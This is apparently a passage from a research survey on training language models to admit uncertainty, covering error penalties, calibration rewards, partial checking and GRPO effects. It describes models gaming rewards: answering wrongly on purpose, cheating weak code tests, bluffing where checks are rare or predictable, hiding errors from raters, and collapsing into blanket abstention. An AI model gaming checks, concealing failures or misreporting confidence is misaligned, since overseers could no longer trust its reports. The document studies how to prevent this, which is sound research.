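Without documents, the binary reward produced more right answers and more wrong ones, and abstentions disappeared. Earlier GPT and LLaMA models had changed in the same way, possibly because raters dislike hedging. Here the reward was based on known answers, so raters' preferences cannot explain the change, and scoring alone can cause it.

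When documents were available, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and errors by 28.9 points compared with the two-valued reward. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who minds an error at least a third as much as they value a right answer. On a set of difficult questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

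Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that 0 works best. But they judged this by subtracting errors from right answers, which assumes the same trade-off as a reward of 0. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 raises the break-even confidence from 50% to 75%. It cut errors from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to about 50.5%. For a user who gains one point from a right answer and loses three from an error, the version trained with 0.5 scores higher.

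Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers while training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, they report that it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.

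The team repeated the test with a larger model on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about one point. Raising it to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but abstention rose to 34% and accuracy fell by about another 25 points, which is roughly seven right answers lost for every error avoided. That trade still improves the score when the penalty is 10, but few people who wanted help with their mathematics would accept it.

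These were separate models, one per penalty. When the researchers trained a single model with a penalty drawn at random and stated in each question, its abstention rate differed by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained on one fixed penalty, equal to the average of the random ones, scored slightly better than the model trained on random penalties. The researchers suspect that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training. This result counts against the proposal to print the rule in every question, which relies on one model adapting to different rules.

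A developer can still combine the separate models by asking the most cautious one first and passing the question to the next whenever a model abstains. On MATH, this got 90.0% right with 1.58 queries per question. A majority vote over 16 answers from the model with no penalty got 91.1%.

Error penalties do not help if abstaining is never the right response in training. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning on mathematics could cut models' refusals on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. A model trained only on solvable problems has no chance to learn that some problems lack the information needed to solve them. Making about 10% of the training mix unanswerable restored much of the lost refusal, with little loss of performance on solvable problems. OpenAI's training on missing images and broken tools works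 on the same principle.

### Paying for an honest confidence figure

Abstention throws information away, since a model that is 70% sure and one that is 5% sure both say "I don't know" at a penalty of 3. The alternative is to require an answer along with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and to score both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a point for a right answer with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950 and which penalises the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome:

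$$\text{right: } 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -c^2$$

A model that is 30% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30%, 0 if it states 0%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. Stating the true probability always gives the highest expected reward. The linear reward in PPO-C, from Leng's team, lacked this property. When the model states its true probability $p$, its expected reward is $p^2$, so training still rewards it for getting more answers right.

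Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that rewards of this kind are equivalent to averaging the penalised exam's score over all thresholds. Suppose an examiner draws a threshold $t$ at random, with low thresholds more likely than high ones (in proportion to $1-t$). The answer counts only if the stated confidence is above $t$, and a mistake is then penalised by $t/(1-t)$. Averaging the score over all thresholds gives exactly the pair of formulas above. The model no longer needs to know which penalty applies, because whoever deploys it can set the threshold afterwards.

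Tan and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with this reward. On all their question sets, its accuracy stayed within about two points of what right-or-wrong training achieved. On a large set of maths problems, its stated confidence matched its accuracy well, while the model given right-or-wrong training was the most overconfident of those compared.

### Wrong on purpose

If the Brier score has too much weight in the reward, a model can do better by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a developer doubles that weight to improve calibration. The expected reward for an honest model becomes $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A model that is 30% sure expects −0.12 for its best attempt, but it gets 0 if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. A logarithmic score has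 the same flaw with a higher cut-off. For the version they tested, deliberate failure earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt up to a confidence of about 65%.

They confirmed it on HotpotQA, a set of questions answered from supplied passages, after randomly removing two passages from each question. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
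| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier, single weight | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier, double weight | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The double-weighted reward reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of advanced maths problems but hardly changed on another, easier set. Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes this difference. In a toy prediction task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, accuracy was 34.4% with the Brier reward and 0% with a logarithmic one. With the logarithmic reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which made its calibration perfect by the usual measures.

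Deliberately wrong answers are often less devious than they sound. Some of the trained models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer. That response is honest enough, but the models no longer attempted questions they could sometimes have answered. Developers can rule out this incentive in advance by checking that the expected reward for honest confidence never falls as $p$, the probability of a correct answer, rises. For the Brier reward, this means a weight of at most 1.

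A sound scoring formula can still produce overconfident models because of how the training algorithm uses the scores. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO made models overconfident when they predicted uncertain outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments, and traced this to GRPO's division by the spread of each group's scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group holds two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it does not, the 70% forecast is better by 0.32. The 70% forecast scores better on average because its margin is four times as large, although it is ahead only 30% of the time. Dividing by the spread makes the two margins equal, so the 90% forecast, which is ahead 70% of the time, earns more reward on average, and training pushes the model towards it.

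The same division can weaken an error penalty. If a group contains one answer and one abstention, the division makes the gap between them the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so a model that is right 80% of the time would learn to answer even where the threshold for answering is 90%. The effect is weaker in larger groups with mixed outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec propose leaving out the division, as Tan and colleagues did in their experiments.

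### When a model stops answering altogether

Heavy penalties carry the opposite risk, that a model learns not to answer. At a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on everything. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% of them by step 300. The model could plainly still solve easy puzzles, but it had learned to abstain before it learned which puzzles were safe to answer.

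*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains why some models that learn to abstain never return to answering. It treats the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate, with a probability $q$ of answering. Each training step moves the gate by an amount proportional to $q(1-q)$. This factor is 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $q = 0.001$, which makes the push 250 times weaker. At that point, a group of eight attempts would include a real answer less than 1% of the time, and when all eight abstain and score 0, the algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from. The penalty for drifting from the starting model does little to reopen the gate, because its pull is multiplied by the same factor and also shrinks toward zero.

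The paper lists three conditions for this collapse, and removing any one prevents it in the cases it analyses. Answering everything must lose points on average. The model's tendency to abstain must rise or fall together across questions, so that failures on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. And abstaining must be one of the model's possible responses, not a decision someone makes later from its confidence. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the collapse happened even on questions the model could still solve. One run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped the collapse, as the theory predicted, but a single run is weak evidence about larger models.

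The proposed fix removes the third condition. The model must always answer and report its confidence, training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, measured by a score such as Brier's, and the deployed system withholds answers below a chosen confidence threshold. This avoids the trap, but it may not give the best results when there are other ways to avoid it. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their abstaining models with one that reported its confidence and abstained below a threshold. The two approaches tied when errors carried no penalty. When errors were penalized, the models trained to abstain scored higher, most clearly at the heaviest penalties, which are also the most likely to make a model stop answering.

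## How does checking only some answers change the incentive to bluff?

An error penalty discourages guessing only when graders notice the errors. Most graders can check only some answers and judge the rest by how they look, so a bluff that would lose three points if checked may earn one point instead. Two small models with invented numbers can illustrate how much checking is enough to discourage bluffing. One covers raters who compare answers, and the other graders who score answers one at a time.

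### Raters who check some of the pairs

Suppose every pair contains a confident wrong answer and a hedged right one, as in the lithium example. Raters check a random share $v$ of the pairs and always pick the right answer in those. In the other pairs, they pick the confident answer 70% of the time. The confident wrong answer then wins $0.7(1-v)$ of all comparisons, which is more than half when $v$ is below 2/7, or about 29%.

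| Pairs checked | Comparisons the wrong answer wins | Reward gap in its favour | Its odds after ideal training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | 200 to 1 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | 11 to 1 |
| 2/7 | 50% | 0 | Even |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 1 to 25 |

The last column assumes that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. Checking a fifth of the pairs removes almost three-quarters of the reward gap, but a strongly optimised model would still give the wrong answer 11 times out of 12. Checking two-fifths makes the wrong answer rare. Under strong optimisation, the wrong answer therefore stays common until the share of pairs checked passes the break-even point, then quickly becomes rare as the share rises further.

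The break-even share of checked pairs rises with raters' bias toward confident answers. If they pick the confident answer in a share $c$ of unchecked pairs, the break-even share is $1 - 1/(2c)$. That is under 6% for the 53% preference implied by the datasets that Zhou's team studied, and 44% for a 90% preference. Even if raters always picked the confident answer when they couldn't check, accurate checks on just over half the pairs would remove the incentive to bluff.

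This is optimistic, because in real preference data the confident answer is often right, and a check then rightly makes it win. If the confident answer were right in half the pairs, it would win 70% of unchecked comparisons and 50% of checked ones, and so more than half overall unless raters checked every pair. A reward model that responded only to tone would therefore still favour confidence. Checks help only if the reward model can learn from them to tell wrong confident answers from right ones.

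### Graders who check some of the answers

Now suppose a grader scores answers one at a time and checks each confident answer with chance $q$. A checked answer earns 1 if it is right and loses $L$ if it is wrong. An unchecked answer earns $s$, the reward for looking knowledgeable, and abstention earns $a$. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$q\,[\,p-(1-p)L\,]+(1-q)\,s$$

from answering. This is more than $a$ when

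$$p > \frac{L+\dfrac{a-(1-q)s}{q}}{1+L}$$

If the right-hand side is negative, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence level, so the threshold is 0. If every answer is checked and abstaining gets no reward, the formula reduces to $L/(1+L)$.

The table takes $L=3$, $s=1$ and $a=0$, so an unchecked bluff earns as much as a right answer.

| Chance of a check | Confidence above which answering pays | Penalty that would restore a 75% threshold |
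|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 |
| 25% | 0% | 15 |
| 10% | 0% | 39 |
| 1% | 0% | 399 |

When the grader checks a quarter of the answers ($q = 1/4$), the expected reward for answering is $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. This is the same as under right-or-wrong scoring with no penalty, so the three-point penalty no longer discourages guessing. To restore the original threshold, the developer must raise the penalty to $4/q - 1$, which is 15.

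Developers can also keep the threshold at 75% by changing the other scores. If unchecked confident answers scored zero ($s = 0$), as abstaining does, the threshold would stay at 75% however rarely the grader checked. Partial checking weakens the penalty only because unchecked confident answers score more than abstaining. But developers may not be free to set $s$ to zero, since it may be the only reward on questions that nobody checks. They could instead give abstaining a score of 0.75, which restores the 75% threshold when $q$ is 25%. A model that is certain of its answer would then gain only 0.25 by giving it, compared with a full point when every answer is checked and abstaining scores zero.

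GRPO's division by the spread of each group's scores also weakens large, rare penalties. When $q$ is 25% and $L$ is 15, a model that is 60% sure of its answer loses 15 points 10% of the time and earns 1 point otherwise, for an average of −0.6, so it should abstain. But in a group with one answer and one abstention, the answer scores higher nine times in ten, and the division makes the rare loss count no more than each gain, so training makes answering more likely.

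Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that penalties have a limited effect in larger groups too. In a group of $K$ responses, no penalty can push one response's normalised score below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is −3.75 for a group of 16. Raising the penalty from 15 to 399 would therefore add little. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the average push against a wrong answer depends on the chance of a check times the reward lost if the answer fails it, so heavy, rare penalties can replace light, frequent ones.

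In one of their experiments, a model could cheat at a number puzzle by changing the target number. They checked 28% of passing answers and increased the penalty to make up for the ones they didn't check. With the division, the model was still cheating on 19% of attempts late in training, although they ran this version only once. Without the division, the rate was below 1% in all three runs.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing the arithmetic directly. They trained a small model on programming problems with a weak test that it could trick, and kept a strict test for occasional checks. Passing the weak test earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure earned 0.5, and a cheat that the strict test caught scored −2.5. If a fraction $q$ of passing answers is checked at random, a cheat should earn $3.5 - 6q$ points on average, which is less than an ordinary failure earns when $q$ is above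 one half. The researchers checked a third of the passing answers. Cheating rose from 24% of attempts at the start to between 46% and 56% at the end, similar to the 53% it reached with no checks.

Checking the same share of passing answers, one third, almost eliminated cheating when the researchers started with the problems on which the fewest of the model's 16 attempts had passed. GRPO rewards an answer for beating the group's average, so a cheat gains most when few other attempts pass, and catching it there removes the most reward. This method also used about half as many checks in total, because fewer answers passed once cheating had died out. The break-even rate of one half therefore applies to random checks, not to all checking. The experiments involved faulty programs, not bluffs about facts. The strict test was also cheap and treated as reliable, and neither would be true of a person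 checking a medical claim.

### Checks that a model can predict

Both models assume that every answer is equally likely to be checked. Suppose instead that a quarter of the questions are maths and the rest are medical, and that a grader checks every maths answer and no medical answers. On average, 25% of answers are still checked, so the penalty from the table above would be 15. On maths, that penalty raises the threshold to 94%, and the model abstains on many problems it would probably get right. On medicine, the penalty never applies and every confident answer earns 1, so the threshold is 0 however large the penalty.

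Training strengthens whatever earned reward on similar questions, so a model can adapt to the grader's habits without deliberately working them out. Maths questions look different from medical ones, for example, and even imperfect clues about which answers will be checked are enough. If half the questions have a 45% chance of being checked and the other half a 5% chance, a penalty of 15 produces a confidence threshold of 86% for the first half and 0 for the second.

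Ratings have the same weakness. If raters check 40% of pairs and all of those are about maths, the confident wrong answer wins none of the maths comparisons and 70% of the others. Its overall win rate is 42%, which makes the checking look successful. But a reward model that can recognise the subject will learn the same reward gap of 0.85 on medicine as if nobody had checked anything.

Checks that take little effort tend to be predictable, because a program can verify some kinds of answer and not others. It may confirm only one of two verdicts, as in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), where a test can prove that code is faulty but not that it is correct. A check can also cover only a predictable part of every answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, using a program that checked only the last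 two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong in the earlier ones. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

Moya and colleagues also prove that developers cannot find such errors from the training record alone. If the program accepts an answer, the record is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise alarms equally often whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. In their experiment, full checks on a random quarter of accepted answers raised accuracy to 95.2%, close to the 97.2% from checking all of them. They used the results to adjust each training step to counter the errors without slowing the rise in accepted answers, so a plain penalty might not work as well. The task was also artificial, with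 a hint planted to make cheating easy.

The obvious remedy for predictable checks is to choose which answers to check at random, after the model has given them, and to include subjects that are hard to check. Li's team targeted its checks based on how the model's other attempts had fared, which the model could not see while writing an answer. Even so, when a caught cheat earned the same reward as an ordinary failure, cheating spread, and the share of cheats that occurred on problems where at least 12 of 16 attempts passed rose from about half to over 80%. The targeted checks started with the problems where the fewest attempts passed, so they no longer found more cheats than random checks did.

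Random selection cannot help with a question that nobody can check, because $q$ is then zero. But a grader who cannot find out the answer may still be able to find out whether anyone could have known it.

### Checking whether a question could be answered

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) uses a mathematical model of human experts to compare checks on answers with checks on questions. In the model, a regulator asks a scientist whether a chemical is harmful. The scientist is either competent or incompetent, and existing research either can or cannot answer the question. Only a competent scientist with an answerable question learns the truth. Scientists know whether they are competent and care mainly about whether the regulator thinks they are.

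Suppose half of 100 scientists are competent and 20% of questions are answerable. On average, 10 scientists know the answer, 40 are competent but were asked an unanswerable question, and 50 are incompetent. If all 90 who don't know say so, a regulator who hears "I don't know" should put the chance that the scientist is competent at 40 in 90, or 44%.

Now suppose the regulator later finds out whether the chemical is harmful. A scientist who bluffs and turns out to be right looks like one of the ten who knew, so the regulator is certain they are competent. A scientist who bluffs and turns out to be wrong has shown only that they didn't know, so the regulator's estimate is 44%, the same as after an honest admission. If the chemical is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, a bluff gives an average estimate of 72%. Scientists who don't know therefore do better by bluffing than by admitting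 it, even though the regulator checks every claim, so the honest arrangement can't last.

This result depends on an assumption about what the regulator may conclude from a wrong guess. A competent scientist with an unanswerable question has the same chance of guessing right as an incompetent one, and the same reasons to guess. Backus and Little assume that people with identical incentives behave identically (game theorists call this a Markov restriction), so a wrong guess cannot be a sign of incompetence in particular. Without that assumption, the regulator could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence. The regulator's estimate that a bluffer is competent would then average 50%, and scientists could still be honest if saying "I don't know" led to a higher estimate, which would be 76% if 80% of scientists were competent. Backus and Little consider such a harsh conclusion about wrong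 guesses arbitrary, but real employers may well draw it.

Checking whether the question was answerable gives the regulator a way to distinguish competent scientists from incompetent ones, because only competent scientists can tell whether a question is answerable. The table shows the regulator's estimate of a scientist's competence when everyone else is honest.

| | Scientist says "I don't know" | Scientist bluffs |
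|---|---|---|
| Question was answerable (20%) | 0% | 100% |
| Question was unanswerable (80%) | 50% | 0% |
| Average for an incompetent scientist | 40% | 20% |

A competent scientist with an unanswerable question knows that the check will confirm it is unanswerable, so they admit ignorance and get 50% rather than bluff and get 0%. Incompetent scientists don't know which row they are in, but they also do better on average by admitting ignorance, because a bluff would probably expose them.

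If $g$ is the share of competent scientists and $e$ the share of answerable questions, everyone is honest when $e \le g/(1+g)$, which is one third in this example. This limit never exceeds one half, so everyone is honest only if most questions are unanswerable. Above the limit, competent scientists generally still admit ignorance, but incompetent ones begin to bluff. In the example, they bluff half the time when half of the questions are answerable, and always when more than two-thirds are. More answerable questions can therefore lead to worse decisions, because the extra bluffs make confident advice less trustworthy.

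The result also holds only if scientists care at least slightly about the regulator's decision, or if the regulator checks the truth as well. Otherwise, a scientist who knows that the chemical is harmful has no reason to say so rather than claim it is harmless.

A language model in training earns a reward rather than a reputation, and developers set the scoring rule. They can deduct three points for a wrong guess, whereas a regulator can't choose to think worse of such a guess than the evidence allows. Checking whether answers are true can therefore bring out admissions of ignorance in training. Backus and Little's pessimistic result applies to right-or-wrong scoring, where a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. It may also apply when human or AI graders score how competent a model seems, if they treat a detected error no more harshly than an admission of ignorance.

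Checks on whether a question can be answered carry over more directly. OpenAI used them in training on missing images, and *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* used them with unanswerable maths problems.

But such checks don't teach a model to admit ignorance about questions that clearly have answers. Suppose a confident answer earns 1 if the question was answerable and loses 3 if it was not, and nobody checks the answer itself. The model does best by answering whenever it is more than 75% sure that the question is answerable. A question about a public figure's birthday clearly has an answer, so a model that doesn't know the date would still invent one. Incompetent scientists in Backus and Little's model admit ignorance because they can't tell which questions are answerable, but language models often can, even when they don't know the answer.

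### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some raters see the same part of a model's work every time and never see the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF learns from such a rater. In the paper's model, the rater sees only a record of an AI agent's work, such as a log, and forms a belief about what the agent did. The rater values each record at the average value of the work that might have produced it, and chooses between two records according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF ignores the difference between the record and the work, so it trains the agent to produce work that looks good to the rater.

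Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this can go wrong, both by comparison with the best possible behaviour:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent's work looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates it by more.
- *Overjustification* means that the rater underestimates the agent's work by less, but the work is actually worse. The agent has given up real value to make a good impression.

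Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The main theorem covers cases where each piece of work always produces the same record. If the behaviour RLHF ideally produces is not truly the best, and the best behaviour would not score highest under RLHF, then the RLHF behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because the RLHF behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so its apparent quality exceeds its real quality by a larger margin. That margin equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the RLHF behaviour must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

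If answers are worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and raters either accept or reject them, then average overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. A bluff that a rater accepts is a simple case of overestimation. The theorem compares the trained model with an ideal one, so it does not imply that training makes a model worse than it was before.

The main example is an agent that must install graphics drivers and can then install a software package called CUDA. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also run the installation with an option that discards error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6. A rater who sees a log that mentions only the drivers cannot tell whether the agent didn't try to install CUDA or hid a failed attempt.

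The next table compares two situations. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure behind such a log at 50%. In the other, CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| | Stop after the drivers | Install CUDA, show errors | Install CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% suspicion: real value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
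| 50% suspicion: apparent value | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% suspicion: real value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 90% suspicion: apparent value | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

To the less suspicious rater, hiding errors looks best even though showing them is better, which is called deceptive inflation. The agent gains from hiding only when it fails, because a visible failure is worth −4 in total, while a log that might conceal one looks worth −2. If hiding a failure reduces its value by a further $r$, hiding looks better than showing whenever the rater's suspicion is below $5/(5+r)$. Here $r$ is 1, so the rater's suspicion would have to be above 83% to prevent this.

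The more suspicious rater prevents hiding but causes a different mistake. The best choice is now to stop, because CUDA will probably fail, but stopping looks terrible to a rater who assumes that a short log means something was hidden. The agent therefore attempts an installation it should have skipped, which is called overjustification. A grader who suspects that every "I don't know" is a cover for laziness could similarly push a language model to give unnecessary answers.

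Occasional access to the full record would help, but in this example the rater would need it often. At 50% suspicion, the rater values a hidden failure at −2 when seeing only the log and at −5 when seeing the full record. If the reward is the average of these values, weighted by how often each view occurs, hiding a failure stops being advantageous only when the rater sees the full record more than two-thirds of the time. A heavier penalty for hidden failures would lower that share, as it did in the scoring model.

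### When partial feedback is still enough

Developers could also try to correct for what the rater cannot see. Suppose they know exactly what the rater believes after seeing each record. With enough comparisons, they can work out how much the rater values each record, which is an average over the things that might have happened. Lang and colleagues prove that the ratings then determine the true value of every course of action, up to a constant that makes no difference, if no other set of rewards would produce the same differences in average value between records.

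The CUDA example does not meet this condition. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the ratings can determine only the average value of those two outcomes, no matter how many are collected. If the rater considers the outcomes equally likely and values the log at 11, both true values could be 11. They could also be 111 with errors switched off and −89 with errors shown, and training on those values would teach the agent to hide errors.

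A similar example satisfies the condition. An agent installs the programming language Python and may then install the package NumPy, which prints nothing if it succeeds. A log that shows only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that NumPy installed silently. But rewards add up step by step, and the rater's judgments of other logs are enough to determine the value of stopping after Python. Developers can use that value and the rater's belief about which one happened to calculate how much the rater values a silent success.

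Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best action. The correction found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the ratings did not determine the true values. They also prove that small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, if the condition holds. Finding out what the rater believes is harder. Real raters don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of events, and they don't choose as consistently as the formula assumes.

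*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a more realistic version in which raters form beliefs about a limited set of features. Lang and Forré cite an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers knew that these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could attribute the approval to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did. The ratings identify the right reward if, across everything raters see, their beliefs vary enough to separate the features that can occur in practice. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate raters' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

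Similarly, developers could attribute a rater's approval of a confident answer to the rater's belief that it was true, which would remove the reward for sounding sure. But to use the corrected reward, the training system must be able to tell whether the hand grasped the ball or whether the answer was true. A simulator records the hand's position, and a computer can keep a record of the errors that an agent left out of its log. No such record exists for a factual question that nobody can check, so developers could establish that raters value truth and still be unable to reward it.

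## What happens in training when only some claims are checked?

A grader can use tests to confirm a verdict that code is faulty, but not a verdict that it is correct. Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov built the experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* around this difference to find out when training teaches a model to bluff.

### The price of an unchecked claim

Their programs came from MBPP, a public collection of short programming problems with solutions. Half of the training items were correct solutions, and half were copies with one small change that introduced a bug. For example, one correct function finds the $n$th term of a sequence that starts at $a$ and rises by $d$ at each step. It computes $a + (n-1)d$, while the buggy copy computes $a + (n-2)d$. With $a = 1$, $d = 2$ and $n = 5$, the correct function returns 9 and the copy returns 7, so this input is a counterexample.

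The model could answer CORRECT, or it could answer BUGGY and give a counterexample. What these answers earn depends on three numbers:

- $b$ is the pay for CORRECT, which the model receives without any check.
- $r$ is the pay for BUGGY with a counterexample that works. If the counterexample fails, BUGGY earns nothing.
- $p$ is the share of the model's counterexamples on faulty programs that work, measured before reinforcement learning.

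The researchers had hidden tests that would have exposed every faulty program, but they deliberately left them out of the reward so that each faulty program represented one whose bug the available tests miss. Calling such a program CORRECT is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt to show the bug earns $pr$ on average.

If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group for a faulty program are bluffs, the expected scores relative to the group's average are

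$$\text{bluff: } \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr) \qquad\qquad \text{attempt: } \frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b)$$

In every group that contains both honest answers and bluffs, training favours whichever earns more reward on average, so honest answers should persist when $pr/b$ is above 1. This is Chow's rule with the roles reversed, because here the bluff is the safe option and the honest answer is the risky one.

One of the coding models had a success rate of 0.735, and the reward $b$ for an unchecked "correct" was 0.3. The reward $r$ for a working counterexample therefore had to be more than $0.3/0.735$, or about 0.41. If $r$ were also 0.3, the average reward for an attempt would be only 0.22. By this rule, rewarding an unchecked "correct" as highly as a proven bug trains the model to bluff unless its counterexamples never fail.

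The rule assumes that GRPO does not divide by the spread of each group's scores. For one of their models, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that dividing would lower the threshold to the point where rewards are equal, but they did not train with it.

### Seven tests of the rule

The researchers tested the rule on two code models, four versions of a model that solved logic puzzles, and a model that answered school maths problems. Each puzzle gives facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. A chain of rules can prove that the goal follows, and a complete list of everything that follows can prove that it doesn't. A program could check both kinds of proof, but the researchers chose to give a reward of $b$ for an unproved "follows", which made it equivalent to CORRECT. In the maths test, the safe option was "I don't know", so setting its relative reward too high would teach the model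 to say it didn't know when it did.

A run counted as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or fewer. For the maths model, the measure was the share of problems it answered. The table shows the nearest ratios at which the runs trained with a working checker all collapsed or all survived.

| Task and starting model | $p$ | All runs collapsed at $pr/b$ of | All runs survived at $pr/b$ of |
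|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same model after extra training on proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same model after extra training on proofs | 0.77 | No collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths, with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

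No run above a ratio of 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. On code, however, the threshold could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2, because the runs at 1.25 were still recovering from a deep fall when training ended. Most of the figures are also based on one or two runs.

The rule failed most clearly in the two cases where models stayed honest at ratios below 1. For example, it predicted that the maths model would stop answering at a ratio of 0.94, but the model still answered 94% of problems. Its accuracy had risen during training, so answering had become the better choice.

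### Why a real check beats random pay

To test whether the model's improvement at proofs explained such results, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery. On puzzles whose goal did not follow, the lottery gave a reward of $r$ for the honest verdict with a fixed probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the proof was valid. The average reward was therefore the same under both at the start, but a model that got better at proofs received more reward only under the checker.

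The researchers ran nine matched pairs below the threshold, all on logic puzzles. Of the nine checked runs, five survived, two collapsed, and two ended in between. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

The clearest comparison was at a ratio of 0.95, with four runs each for the checker and the lottery. A bluff earned a reward of 0.60, while an honest attempt was worth about 0.57 at the start, so bluffs began to replace attempts in both kinds of run. Under the checker, the success rate then rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which made an attempt worth 0.64, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. The lottery runs ended at 1% honest or less.

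The success rate might have risen only because the model stopped attempting difficult puzzles. To rule this out, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the trained models' attempts with the starting model's attempts on the same puzzles. Easier puzzles accounted for about 1 point of the 12-point rise, and better proofs for about 11. Besides changing the rewards for current answers, checking therefore makes honest answers more likely to succeed later. Honesty can recover if the success rate rises before the model stops attempting puzzles.

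This improvement rescues only models that start close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.80, every checked run collapsed. At 0.93, two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, but after 100 steps one was 76% honest and the other 35%. The researchers also simulated the process and recorded the simulation's predictions for three new checked runs at 0.92 on the harder puzzles. The simulation gave each run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None survived, though they ended 20% to 47% honest, while the matching lottery runs ended near zero.

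### Why honesty can fall before it rises

Honesty can fall at first even when the ratio is above 1. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder initially called 66% of faulty programs buggy. That share fell to 26% after ten steps and 0% after 30, then rose to 39% by step 100.

The reason is that CORRECT is a bluff on faulty programs but the right answer on correct ones. Training on correct programs pushes the model towards CORRECT, and much of this push carries over to faulty programs. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that a training step makes the model more honest when

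$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{faulty}}}$$

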